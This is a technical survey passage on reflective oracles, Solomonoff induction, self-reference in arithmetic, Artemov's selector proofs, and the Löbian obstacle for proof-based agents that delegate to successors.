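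Under Leike and colleagues' looser definition, the search may end at different points on different runs, so they take the average end point as the completed probability. This works for outputs of 0 and 1 but is hard to extend to more symbols, because each symbol has a separate query with its own crossover value, and these values must add up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues build that requirement into the definition. In the existence proof, eval(M) then becomes a list of probabilities that sum to 1, and the rest of the argument hardly changes.

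### Limit-computability

Kakutani's theorem implies that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. No program can compute one, even approximately. If a program could compute O(M, x, p) to within ⅓, a contrary machine could use that program, instead of consulting the oracle, to compute the oracle's answer about itself at the threshold ½, and then do the opposite. Nothing in this computation is random, so the machine's output would be certain, and the oracle's answer would have to be certain too. An accuracy of ⅓ is enough to tell 0 from 1, so the machine would always contradict the oracle.

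Some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that approach the right values. A logical inductor's final probabilities are also limit-computable. Limit-computability is the weakest sense in which finite computation can approximate something. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, is not even limit-computable.

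To prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, Leike and colleagues search through finite approximations:

1. *Partial oracles.* Put all the queries in a list. A k-partial oracle assigns to each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. For each k, there are only finitely many of these.
2. *A finite test.* Run each machine from the first k queries for k steps, with the partial oracle in place of O. To allow for rounding, slightly lower the probability of each answer, and stop the run without output in the remaining cases. Also stop it if the machine asks a query that is not yet on the list. This gives cautious estimates of how likely each output is. The partial oracle passes if its answers meet the reflectivity conditions for these estimates.
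3. *An infinite path.* Take any reflective oracle and round its probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The result passes the test for every k, because the cautious estimates never exceed the true probabilities. Each of these partial oracles also extends the one before, meaning that no earlier entry changes by more than 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
4. *The search.* Start with a 1-partial oracle that passes and keep looking for an extension that passes. If there is none, go back and try another branch. There are finitely many options at each level and at least one infinite path, so the search returns to each level only finitely often.
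5. *The limit.* The entries at each level eventually settle, and the settled partial oracles converge. The cautious estimates rise towards the true probabilities, so the limit is a reflective oracle.

We can't tell when a level has settled, because a partial oracle that passes a thousand further tests may still have no extension. There are also more than 10³⁰ candidate partial oracles for k = 10. The search never uses Kakutani's theorem, but the proof needs it in step 3 to guarantee an infinite path.

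Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to any finite alphabet. Their test also requires that a machine's answers never switch from 0 back to 1 as the threshold rises, and that at most one threshold for each symbol has a random answer. For each machine, they take the largest threshold with answer 1 for each symbol and require these to add up to at most 1. The smallest thresholds with answer 0 must add up to at least 1. As the list of queries grows, both totals approach the sum of the crossover values, so that sum must be exactly 1.

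Leike and colleagues conclude that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, meaning that no single machine can decide which programs halt by consulting whichever reflective oracle it is given. Such a machine would work with a limit-computable reflective oracle O. Being able to decide halting is enough to compute any limit-computable function to a chosen accuracy, so a machine could compute O and contradict it as before.

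Some reflective oracles can still solve the halting problem. Wyeth and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, some reflective oracle completes the output of a machine that never halts so that it has exactly that distribution. One such distribution assigns probability 1 to the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. A machine with the corresponding oracle can then read the answers one by one.

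### A universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, describes an ideal predictor for a sequence of bits. The predictor combines the predictions of a large class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. If a hypothesis has weight w, the predictor gives every string at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and is said to *dominate* the hypothesis. If w is 1/1,024, for example, the hypothesis can give the observed sequence at most 1,024 times the probability that the predictor does, however long the sequence gets.

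Ideally, the hypotheses would be all the computable processes and nothing else, but no program can list exactly these, for the same reason that no program can list exactly the programs that always answer. Solomonoff induction therefore includes programs that may stop giving answers. As a result, the combined predictor's forecasts are only limit-computable, so a process that depends on them may not be among its hypotheses. One such process always outputs the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above ½.

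Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an ordinary oracle, whose answers are not random, does not remove this mismatch. If all the hypotheses can use the oracle, the predictor's forecasts are still only limit-computable with it. A stronger oracle can compute those forecasts, but it also allows new hypotheses, and it cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class.

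With a reflective oracle O, the predictor can belong to a class whose members' forecasts can all be computed using O. We can list all the machines that use O, and completion turns each into a process that always gives a next-bit probability, which we can find by binary search. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains a predictor ξ that dominates every member.

Their construction depends on self-representation. Let m(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the string x. To find the probability that the next bit is a, we would normally divide m(xa) by m(x). The weights may be such that we can approximate m only from below, and if the divisor is too small, the result is too large. The machine for ξ therefore divides by ξ(x), its own completed probability for x. It has its own text by the second recursion theorem, and it finds ξ(x) by binary search without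 running itself. The machine outputs a with probability m(xa)/ξ(x). Completion never lowers a probability, so

ξ(xa) ≥ ξ(x) · m(xa)/ξ(x) = m(xa).

Since m(xa) includes every hypothesis with its weight, ξ dominates them all.

The process that outputs the bit to which ξ assigns the lower probability is now one of the hypotheses, because it can query O about ξ. It outputs 0 when ξ's forecast for 1 is above ½ and 1 when the forecast is below ½, so the forecast is off by more than ½ each time. Since ξ dominates the process, errors this large happen only finitely often, with probability 1. After some point, the forecast is always exactly ½, and the bit is the oracle's random answer.

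Wyeth and colleagues use the same class of machines to study game players who learn about one another.

### Predicting from incomplete models

A rule can predict some bits of a sequence and leave the rest unconstrained. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no program can generate. Kusum reports a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule. They use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, infinitely often, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1. A normalized version, whose probabilities for the next bit always add up to 1, learns every computable rule of this kind.

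Kusum proves a more general result for ξ. An incomplete model gives a computable lower and upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, for every possible history. For the repetition rule, both bounds equal the preceding bit at even positions, and they are 0 and 1 at odd positions. Let dₜ be the distance between ξ's forecast at time t and the permitted interval. For every process that stays within the bounds, computable or not,

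2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2.

E is the expected value under that process, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model. The total error is finite, so the forecasts approach the permitted intervals with probability 1. If K + C were 100, for example, we would expect at most about 3,500 of ξ's forecasts in the infinite sequence to miss the interval by more than 0.1.

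The proof compares ξ with a corrected version that moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest bound. O can compute these corrections, so the corrected version is one of the hypotheses that ξ dominates, and its total advantage over ξ has a fixed limit. But each correction improves the expected score by at least 2dₜ², so the corrections can't remain large. The argument doesn't apply to the ordinary predictor, because its corrected version need not be among its hypotheses.

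It follows that ξ learns the repetition rule on every sequence that obeys it, no matter how an adversary chooses the odd bits. It also learns probabilistic rules, such as "each even bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9". Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the normalized ordinary predictor can learn such rules, and the question remains open. Kusum extends the result for ξ to bounds on events over the next m bits, for any fixed m.

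Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, even if no hypothesis fits it. For example, we can count only the times when ξ's forecast for 1 is between 0.6 and 0.7, giving less weight to forecasts near either end of that range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted proportion of 1s gets arbitrarily close to the range. The smaller weights near the ends matter because a test that gave every forecast in the range full weight, and all others none, could fail on a sequence that always does the opposite of ξ's forecast. Such a sequence has a 0 whenever the forecast for 1 is above ½.

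Since O can compute ξ's forecasts, it can compute any hypothesis that we can construct from them. Kusum asks whether the forecasts alone are enough to reconstruct every hypothesis in the class, and shows that they are for a slightly altered predictor, whose forecasts encode the probabilities of all the hypotheses. After each history that consists of some number of 1s followed by a single 0, the altered predictor's forecast is ⅓ + p/3, where p is one of these probabilities. Multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 gives p. Any sequence passes through at most one such history, so at most one forecast changes along it, and the altered predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ does. We do not know whether the forecasts of ξ itself are enough to reconstruct every hypothesis, or whether there is another dominating predictor in the class whose forecasts are not.

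## The dispute over what makes a representation about the system itself

On the encoding view, a formula represents provability in a theory if it holds of the right Gödel numbers. Many formulas meet this condition, but PA proves very different things about them. Logicians therefore disagree about whether a formula must also express the right property. For example, "equilateral" and "equiangular" express different properties, and it takes a proof to show that they apply to the same triangles.

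### Two harmless proofs of "consistency"

Under Rosser's predicate Prov*, a proof of a sentence counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of the sentence's negation. If PA is consistent, this extra clause excludes nothing. Yet PA proves ¬Prov*(⌜⊥⌝), which looks like the claim that PA is consistent:

1. PA proves ¬⊥. Let k be the code of a proof.
2. No number up to k codes a proof of ⊥, and PA can verify this by checking each one.
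3. A number above k that coded a proof of ⊥ would violate the extra clause, because k is smaller and codes a proof of ¬⊥.
4. So no number meets the definition for ⊥.

Step 3 shows only that Prov* would not count a proof of ⊥ with a code above k, not that no such proof exists, so the theorem is no evidence that PA is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem still holds, because Prov* fails at least one of the conditions D2 and D3. PA also cannot prove that Prov and Prov* are equivalent for ⊥, since it would then prove Con(PA).

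In 1960 Solomon Feferman obtained a similar effect with the ordinary notion of proof and an unusual description of the axioms. Let Ax*(x) mean "x codes an axiom of PA, and no contradiction follows from the axioms with codes up to x". If PA is consistent, Ax* is true of exactly the axioms of PA. For each individual axiom, PA proves that Ax* is true of it, because PA proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms.

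Suppose a contradiction followed from axioms that satisfy Ax*. Its proof would use only finitely many of them. If x is the largest of their codes, Ax*(x) implies that no contradiction follows from these axioms. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that the axioms satisfying Ax* are consistent. The argument would still work if PA were inconsistent, but Ax* would then leave out some of PA's axioms. Provability from the axioms satisfying Ax* meets D1 and D2, so it must fail D3.

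### Kreisel's answer to Henkin

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about a formula with Gödel number q that *expresses* the proposition that the formula with Gödel number q is provable. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) points out that he did not ask about every sentence equivalent to its own provability. The sentence 0 = 0 is one of these, and it is clearly not what he had in mind.

The logician Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula we use for provability. He counted P(x) as expressing provability in T if T proves P(n̄) for exactly those n that code theorems of T. He then gave two such formulas, one leading to a provable sentence and the other to a refutable one.

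Henkin found simpler examples. They need a language with a symbol for the diagonal function d, so that a single term can name a sentence. For any formula A(x), let e be the Gödel number of A(d(x)), and let t be the term d(ē). The value of t is then the Gödel number of A(t). We also assume that T is sound, so that Prov meets Kreisel's condition. Here is the refutable sentence:

1. Take the formula x ≠ x ∧ Prov(x). The method gives a term t whose value is the Gödel number of t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t).
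2. Let P(x) be the formula x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x).
3. Then P(t) is the sentence t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t), so t names P(t). If P expresses provability, P(t) expresses its own provability.
4. T refutes P(t), because it refutes t ≠ t.
5. P meets Kreisel's condition. It agrees with Prov about every sentence except P(t), which is not a theorem, and T does not prove P of it.

For the provable sentence, we replace ≠ with = and ∧ with ∨. The predicate is then x = t ∨ Prov(x), and the sentence follows from t = t.

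In a 1954 review, Henkin rejected both predicates. He objected that the second expresses that x is provable *or equal to a certain number*, which is a different proposition from "x is provable" even though both hold of the same numbers. He wanted an answer for the standard formula, and Löb gave one the following year.

Löb did not have to decide which formulas express provability, because his theorem covers every predicate that meets the three conditions. But these conditions don't single out provability. Halbach and Visser note that the formula x = x also meets them.

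Kreisel's condition can also exclude formulas that seem good. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, and hence that every sentence has a proof in it. Its provability predicate, though constructed in the usual way, therefore fails the condition.

### When a sentence ascribes a property to itself

Henkin and others objected to Kreisel's predicates, but Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, notes that hardly anyone questioned how Kreisel obtained the term t. Applying the standard diagonal method to the same predicate P(x), which is x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x), gives a different term u, whose value is the Gödel number of P(u). T proves u ≠ t, so P(u) is equivalent to Prov(u), and by Löb's theorem T proves P(u). But T refutes P(t), which also applies P to its own Gödel number.

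Halbach and Visser conclude in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* that the behaviour of arithmetic sentences said to ascribe a property to themselves depends on the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the method of constructing the fixed point. They discuss a criterion that they think Kreisel and Henkin implicitly shared. Under this criterion, a sentence ascribes to itself the property expressed by A(x) if it has the form A(t) and the value of t is the sentence's own Gödel number.

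*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) uses a looser standard, which requires only that the theory prove the sentence equivalent to a claim about its own Gödel number. The incompleteness theorems require no more than this, but under this standard 0 = 0 counts as a sentence about its own provability.

Even the stricter criterion is too permissive. The sentence t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t) contains t three times. It results from substituting t for x in x ≠ x ∧ Prov(x), in x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x), or in any of five other formulas. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, point out that the sentence meets the criterion for all seven formulas, so it could ascribe up to seven different properties to itself.

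They therefore require a *uniform* method, which constructs the self-referring term from any formula by the same basic steps, such as substitution and naming. Gödel's method is uniform, but Kreisel's trick works only for a predicate that already contains the term.

The requirement also excludes sentences that refer to themselves only because of a contrived coding. Suppose every code is even, and T refutes Prov(n̄) for every odd n. We can then make an odd number m the new code of the sentence Prov(m̄). That sentence now refers to itself, and T refutes it, but no uniform method produces it. The standard diagonal method still gives a provable sentence under this coding.

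But uniformity is not always enough. Grabmayr and colleagues show that even a uniform method can produce a refutable sentence like Kreisel's if the theory, coding and way of naming numbers are specially chosen. They can exclude such cases by also requiring that names do not lead back in a circle. They need a stronger requirement, that every chain of names ends, to exclude another construction.

Visser has also devised a coding in which, for every formula A(x), some number n is the code of A(n̄). A sentence can then contain the numeral for its own Gödel number, which is impossible in the toy numbering. In *Self-reference upfront*, Grabmayr and Visser (2023) find that such codings provide self-reference even in very weak languages. They suggest that whether genuine self-reference is possible in arithmetic depends more on the coding than logicians usually believe.

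A good coding and a uniform method do not guarantee the expected answer. Visser constructed a predicate V(x) equivalent to "x is not the sentence that the standard method produces from V, and x has a proof". The standard method produces a refutable sentence from V. Lavinia Picollo found a predicate from which the same method produces a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Both predicates meet Kreisel's condition, so the unexpected answers come from the choice of predicate.

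None of this affects ordinary provability, because all its fixed points are provably equivalent, but it does affect truth. PA has predicates σ(x) for which it proves σ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every Σ₁ sentence φ. Every Σ₁ sentence, true or false, is then a fixed point of σ, so this equivalence doesn't determine whether PA proves "This is a true Σ₁ sentence". According to Halbach, PA refutes the natural version, provided that the coding gives longer expressions larger numbers. But Vann McGee observed that "x has a proof in IΣ₁" also meets the definition of a truth predicate for Σ₁ sentences. With that predicate, the sentence is provable by Löb's theorem. Halbach hopes for results about Gödel's and Henkin's sentences that hold under all reasonable choices, but he doubts that arithmetic can represent self-reference in full.

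### Artemov's selector proofs

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that the standard sentence Con(PA) is itself a poor expression of consistency. He first made this claim in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, attributes to David Hilbert the view that consistency is a series of statements, one for each derivation:

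0 does not code a proof of ⊥, 1 does not code a proof of ⊥, 2 does not code a proof of ⊥, …

PA proves every statement in this series by calculation. But this fact alone is not a proof in PA of the whole series, so Artemov asks for a *selector proof*, which has two parts. The selector is a simple computable function s that, given n, outputs a PA proof of the nth statement. The verifier is a single PA proof that s always succeeds:

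PA proves ∀x (s(x) codes a proof of the statement "x does not code a proof of ⊥").

His selector works as follows:

1. Given a derivation D, find a number n large enough to cover the complexity of every formula in D. PA has a partial truth predicate Trₙ for formulas up to that complexity.
2. Join the formulas of D into one conjunction. PA proves this conjunction, because D itself proves each part.
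3. PA therefore proves that the conjunction satisfies Trₙ.
4. PA also proves that ⊥ does not satisfy Trₙ, so ⊥ is not in D.

By Tarski's theorem, no single truth predicate works for every D, but the selector can use a different one for each. Although PA can verify the whole procedure, it does not prove Con(PA), because it cannot prove in general that whatever s(x) proves is true.

Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept such proofs. A textbook proves the principle of complete induction by showing how to derive it for any given formula, and nobody takes the lack of a single sentence covering all formulas to mean that PA fails to prove the principle.

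He also gives an example that Moshe Vardi raised in discussion. The theory in this example is built by starting with PA, repeatedly adding the consistency sentence of the theory so far, and combining all the finite stages. Any derivation in the combined theory belongs to some stage, and the next stage has an axiom stating that this stage is consistent. The combined theory can therefore prove, for each of its derivations, that the derivation is free of contradiction, although it can't prove its own standard consistency sentence.

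One objection is that an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026) replies in *Provability of Consistency* that the evidence for consistency comes from the informal mathematical argument, and that formalizing this argument in PA shows only that it uses no assumptions beyond PA.

A harder problem is that PA can verify a fake selector. Given x, this selector checks whether x codes a proof of ⊥. If x does not, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive the statement that x does *not* code a proof of ⊥. The output is a valid proof of that statement in both cases, so the fake selector satisfies the formal definition. Artemov agrees that it does not establish consistency and compares it with Rosser's trick. Ruling it out takes an informal judgement about what a proof means, but he replies that the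 usual view needs the same kind of judgement to prefer Con(PA) to Rosser's sentence. This reply is fair, but it means that the formal result alone cannot show that PA proves its own consistency.

Artemov's construction works for any theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, including PA + ¬Con(PA). That theory would prove its own consistency in his sense while proving that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in it. He can answer that every statement in the series is true and that no such number exists, but it is strange that a theory can prove its consistency in this sense and also prove that it is inconsistent.

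The argument that Con(PA) is too strong rests on non-standard models, in which "for all x" also covers objects that are not ordinary numbers. Artemov agrees that Con(PA) and the series are equivalent for ordinary numbers. But the same argument would apply to other general statements about numbers. PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem, and it can verify a method for constructing those proofs. If this is enough to prove consistency, we need a reason why it is not also enough to prove Goodstein's theorem, which logicians regard as unprovable in PA.

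Selector proofs have limits. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), even though PA proves every statement in the series. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) calls this a firm upper limit on Artemov's program, but also finds infinitely many sound extensions of PA whose consistency PA can prove by selectors. It leaves open whether all of these proofs are informative in Artemov's sense.

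A lemma by Gadsby shows exactly where the second incompleteness theorem applies. If PA can prove that all of a selector's outputs use only some fixed, finite set of PA's axioms, then PA also proves the general statement. For consistency, the general statement is Con(PA), so a consistent PA cannot prove such a limit for any selector proof of its own consistency. This includes the fake selector, because although it outputs only simple calculations if PA is consistent, and these need only a fixed, finite set of axioms, PA cannot rule out that some x codes a proof of ⊥.

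### The test for programs

For a program, the test is Smith's causal connection, which requires that changing the description change how the program runs. The environments and continuations of 3-Lisp pass this test, but the program that counts its own characters fails it. If we change its stored text during the run, it may print another number, but it will still follow its original instructions. The description must also be accurate, because something can affect a program without describing it, as a setting for screen brightness does.

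Whether a stored program accurately represents the running one depends on how finely we compare them. Kavvos distinguishes programs that have the same observable behaviour, programs that also use the same resources, and programs that have the same text. If the stored program gives the same answers as the running one but more slowly, it accurately describes what the running program computes, but not how.

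No formula of PA passes the test for programs, because PA has no run that a formula could affect. A defender of the encoding view can reply that a map is about a city even though redrawing the map does not change the city.

### What would settle the dispute

Some require only that a formula pick out the right set of sentences. For them, it is enough that the theory proves the formula of exactly the Gödel numbers of those sentences, and Rosser's and Kreisel's predicates pass this test. Henkin also wanted the formula to express the right property. To satisfy him, an answer would have to hold for every reasonable choice of coding, formula and method. Löb's theorem comes close to giving such an answer for provability, but Halbach and Visser acknowledge that no one has yet worked out which choices are reasonable.

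Artemov would accept an informative proof of the whole series, if PA can formalize that proof. His opponents would accept only a PA proof of Con(PA), which cannot exist if PA is consistent. Since both sides accept the second incompleteness theorem and the selector proof, another theorem about PA is unlikely to settle the dispute. The two sides need an argument about what a consistency proof is supposed to establish. Those who require a causal connection between a description and the program it describes can test for one by changing the description and checking whether the program follows the new version.

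## The dispute over whether an agent must prove its own reasoning sound

People who accept Peano arithmetic rely on its theorems without proving that it is sound. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot do this when it delegates, because delegating is itself an act that needs a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent can approve its own acts one at a time, but it cannot approve a successor that works the same way. Some researchers think a better theory must overcome this limit on self-trust, while others think trust never required a proof of soundness.

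### The Löbian obstacle

The agent reasons in a theory T, which contains PA and facts about the agent's surroundings. Let G be a safety condition, such as "no disaster ever happens". The agent does an act b only if T proves "if I do b, then G". It considers building a successor that also uses T and follows the same rule. D(b) means "the successor does b".

1. To build the successor, the agent needs a proof in T that G will hold if it does so.
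2. The agent knows the successor's program. T therefore proves, for each act b, that if the successor does b, then □(D(b) → G).
3. To get from there to G, the agent needs □(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G). This means that if T proves b safe, then b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves D(b) → G.
5. So the agent cannot rely on the mere fact that the successor will have a proof. It has to prove the safety of each possible act itself.

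If the successor could do only three things, the agent might check all three. But a more capable successor is useful because it will find acts that the agent could not have found. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such a successor *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) requires any theory of trust to allow that the first agent may be unable to predict what the second will do, and Step 5 fails this requirement.

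The obstacle also prevents the agent from approving its own continued operation, because leaving itself switched on until tomorrow amounts to building a successor with the same theory and the same rule.

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest workaround uses a stack of theories, each with a reflection principle for the one below. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on down to an agent that uses T₀, which cannot approve any successor. Each generation can prove less than the one before, although the purpose was to build better reasoners.

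The chain need not end. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of true theories, all at least as strong as PA, in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Consistency is enough if G is a Π₁ sentence, because a consistent theory containing PA proves no false Π₁ sentences.

We can build such a sequence as follows. Let PA₀ be PA, and let PA_{k+1} be PA_k with the added axiom that PA_k is consistent. The theory Sₙ is PA with one extra axiom: if x is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then PA_{x−n} is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such x, and the axiom is true for every n. Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases:

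- *ZFC is consistent.* ZFC proves all the axioms of Sₙ₊₁, so Sₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
- *ZFC is inconsistent.* Let x be the smallest code of a contradiction. Sₙ can check that x is greater than n. By the extra axiom, PA_{x−n} is consistent. It proves that PA_{x−n−1} is consistent, and it can verify that x is the smallest code. It therefore proves all the axioms of Sₙ₊₁, which must be consistent.

The theories count down from x, but if ZFC is consistent, no such x exists, so the countdown never reaches the bottom. An agent that approves its successor on these grounds has a valid proof, but not for the reason its designer would have wanted. Each theory is also weaker than the one before.

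### Trust that counts down

In another construction, usually called parametric polymorphism, all the agents use the same theory. Let W be PA with a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and with this axiom for every formula φ:

κ > 0 → (Prov_W(⌜φ(κ)⌝) → φ(κ − 1)).

W has an axiom that lets it conclude about κ − 1 anything it proves about κ. We can show from outside W, by induction on κ, that W is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom requires nothing. If all W's theorems are true when κ is n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1, and so are all the theorems.

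Each agent now does an act only if W proves that no disaster will follow for κ steps. Suppose that building the successor takes one step and is harmless in itself. The agent reasons:

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will act only on a proof in W that no disaster follows its act for κ steps.
3. By the axiom, no disaster follows that act for κ − 1 steps.
4. Adding the step spent on building, no disaster happens for κ steps.

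This argument meets the agent's own standard, so the agent may build the successor, and the successor may build another in the same way. Since W is sound for every value of κ, each agent's acts are safe for any number of steps. But that conclusion requires our argument from outside W. The agent itself proves safety only for κ steps, and the construction does not allow it to approve a successor with stronger axioms.

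An agent that trusts its own reasoning too much could do worse than one that trusts it too little. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that can put off an important task. One such agent must make sure a button is eventually pressed, and it fully trusts proofs by its later selves. It knows that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and that it doesn't need to press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares show that naive designs in their model lead either to this "procrastination paradox" or to the Löbian obstacle.

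W avoids the paradox if the rule is to prove that the button gets pressed within κ days. The proof must cover κ = 0, so the agent has to press the button today and can't leave the job to a successor that could do it better tomorrow.

### Weaver's assertible sentences

Trust can fail even when an agent delegates only reasoning. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform some act once it has proved a sentence φ. The machine programs an assistant to search for proofs in T, the theory the machine itself uses. When the assistant reports success, the machine knows that T proves φ but cannot infer φ from this. It still has to go through the proof line by line.

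We could fix this by letting the machine act when it proves □φ, as well as when it proves φ. But it might prove φ ∨ □φ without being able to prove either φ or □φ. Or it might need to prove "for all n, ψ(n)" and be able to prove only that every ψ(n) has a proof. The consistency of PA is an example of the second problem, as the debate over Artemov's selector proofs showed.

Weaver adds a predicate for sentences that are *assertible*, meaning that we have a perfect rational justification for asserting them. His axioms include these principles:

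- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, then so is ψ.
- If ψ(n) is assertible for every n, then so is "for all n, ψ(n)".

Weaver leaves out the principle that whatever is assertible is true, and also gives up the law of excluded middle, φ ∨ ¬φ, for sentences that contain the assertibility predicate. Without these two principles, "This sentence is not assertible" does not lead to a contradiction. The system refutes the sentence but cannot conclude that the sentence is not assertible.

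A further axiom states that the system's main axioms are assertible. By induction on the length of proofs, the system then proves that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. To remedy the machine's problem, Weaver adds a rule that whenever φ licenses an act, the assertibility of φ licenses it too. Under this rule, the assistant's report is enough to license the act, and so are the proofs of φ ∨ □φ and of "each ψ(n) has a proof".

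Much of our trust now rests on the licensing rule, which we have to justify from outside the system. Weaver's axioms would also hold if every sentence were assertible, so a system's proof that its theorems are assertible is weak evidence by itself. Stronger support comes from his theorem that if the base theory is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency would not be enough, because if the base theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but unsound, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

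Delegating actions is harder, because the first agent must approve every judgement that its successor might make. Weaver adds an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater by 1 than the next. The first agent acts only if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, where "twice over" means that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The successor follows the same rule with κ₂ in place of κ₁. Whatever the successor proves is assertible, which adds one level to κ₂ and gives κ₁, so the first agent may activate the successor.

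No whole numbers satisfy all the equations, since they would have to decrease forever. The system is still consistent because any proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and whole numbers can satisfy those if the first is large enough. Weaver considers Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but nonstandard, admits the same of his own, and doubts that the problem as they posed it has a standard solution.

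### Dropping an axiom about knowledge

Philosophers and game theorists use logics of knowledge and belief that resemble provability logic, with Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that most of these logics fail if the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge. In them, the agent knows every theorem, knows what follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows what it knows (*positive introspection*, Kφ → KKφ). These are the three conditions for Löb's theorem. Since only true sentences can be known, logics of knowledge also have the axiom Kφ → φ, and by Löb's theorem the agent then knows every sentence. The standard logic of belief lacks this axiom, but it implies that the agent never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem the agent then believes one.

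Ahrenbach drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, and replaces it with a weaker axiom in each of two logics. In the first, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it does not know φ. In the second, the agent believes φ only if it does not *know* that it does not know φ. The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails in both. Ahrenbach thinks this suits agents like human beings, who often do not know whether they know something.

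The drawback of this change looks acceptable, but the change does not go far enough. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom Kφ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and he insists that agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "I do not know N".

1. N ↔ ¬KN.
2. KN → N, because knowledge is true.
3. From 1 and 2, KN implies ¬KN, so ¬KN.
4. From 1 and 3, N.
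5. The agent knows every theorem, so KN, which contradicts 3.

This is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It does not use positive introspection, so dropping that axiom cannot remove the paradox. The argument does not apply to the belief operator, since beliefs may be false. But neither of Ahrenbach's logics lets an agent conclude in general that its beliefs are true, and it would need that conclusion to approve a successor that shares them.

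### The case that trust needs no such proof

A defender of the agent can object that the obstacle rests on a bad definition of trust. Any sensible agent trusts its own reasoning, so a definition that implies otherwise must be wrong. An agent that uses T already treats a proof in T as a good reason to act. If its successor also acts only on proofs in T, the agent has the same reason to accept those proofs as it has to accept its own. The agent follows the rule "act on what T proves" without having to prove the rule sound, just as mathematicians do.

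This is a good account of how an agent can use proofs it is given. Delegation is different because the agent must decide before the successor has found any proofs. If the agent accepts the successor on the assumption that T is sound, its decision rests on a stronger theory, T plus that assumption. It can then approve a successor that uses T alone, but not one that relies on the same assumption, so the same problem arises for the stronger theory. The defender can reply that the decision to delegate should not depend on a formal theory. But then the agent is no longer proof-based, and we need another account of when trust is justified.

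Probabilistic reasoning offers one such account. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. A logical inductor, for example, learns to trust its later prices without proving that they are right. Fallenstein and Soares knew of this alternative but chose formal proof for their 2015 report on Vingean reflection. They argued that standard expected utility theory assumes an agent can already work out what its successor will do, and that formal proof was the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

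### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, and so has no motive to change those properties.

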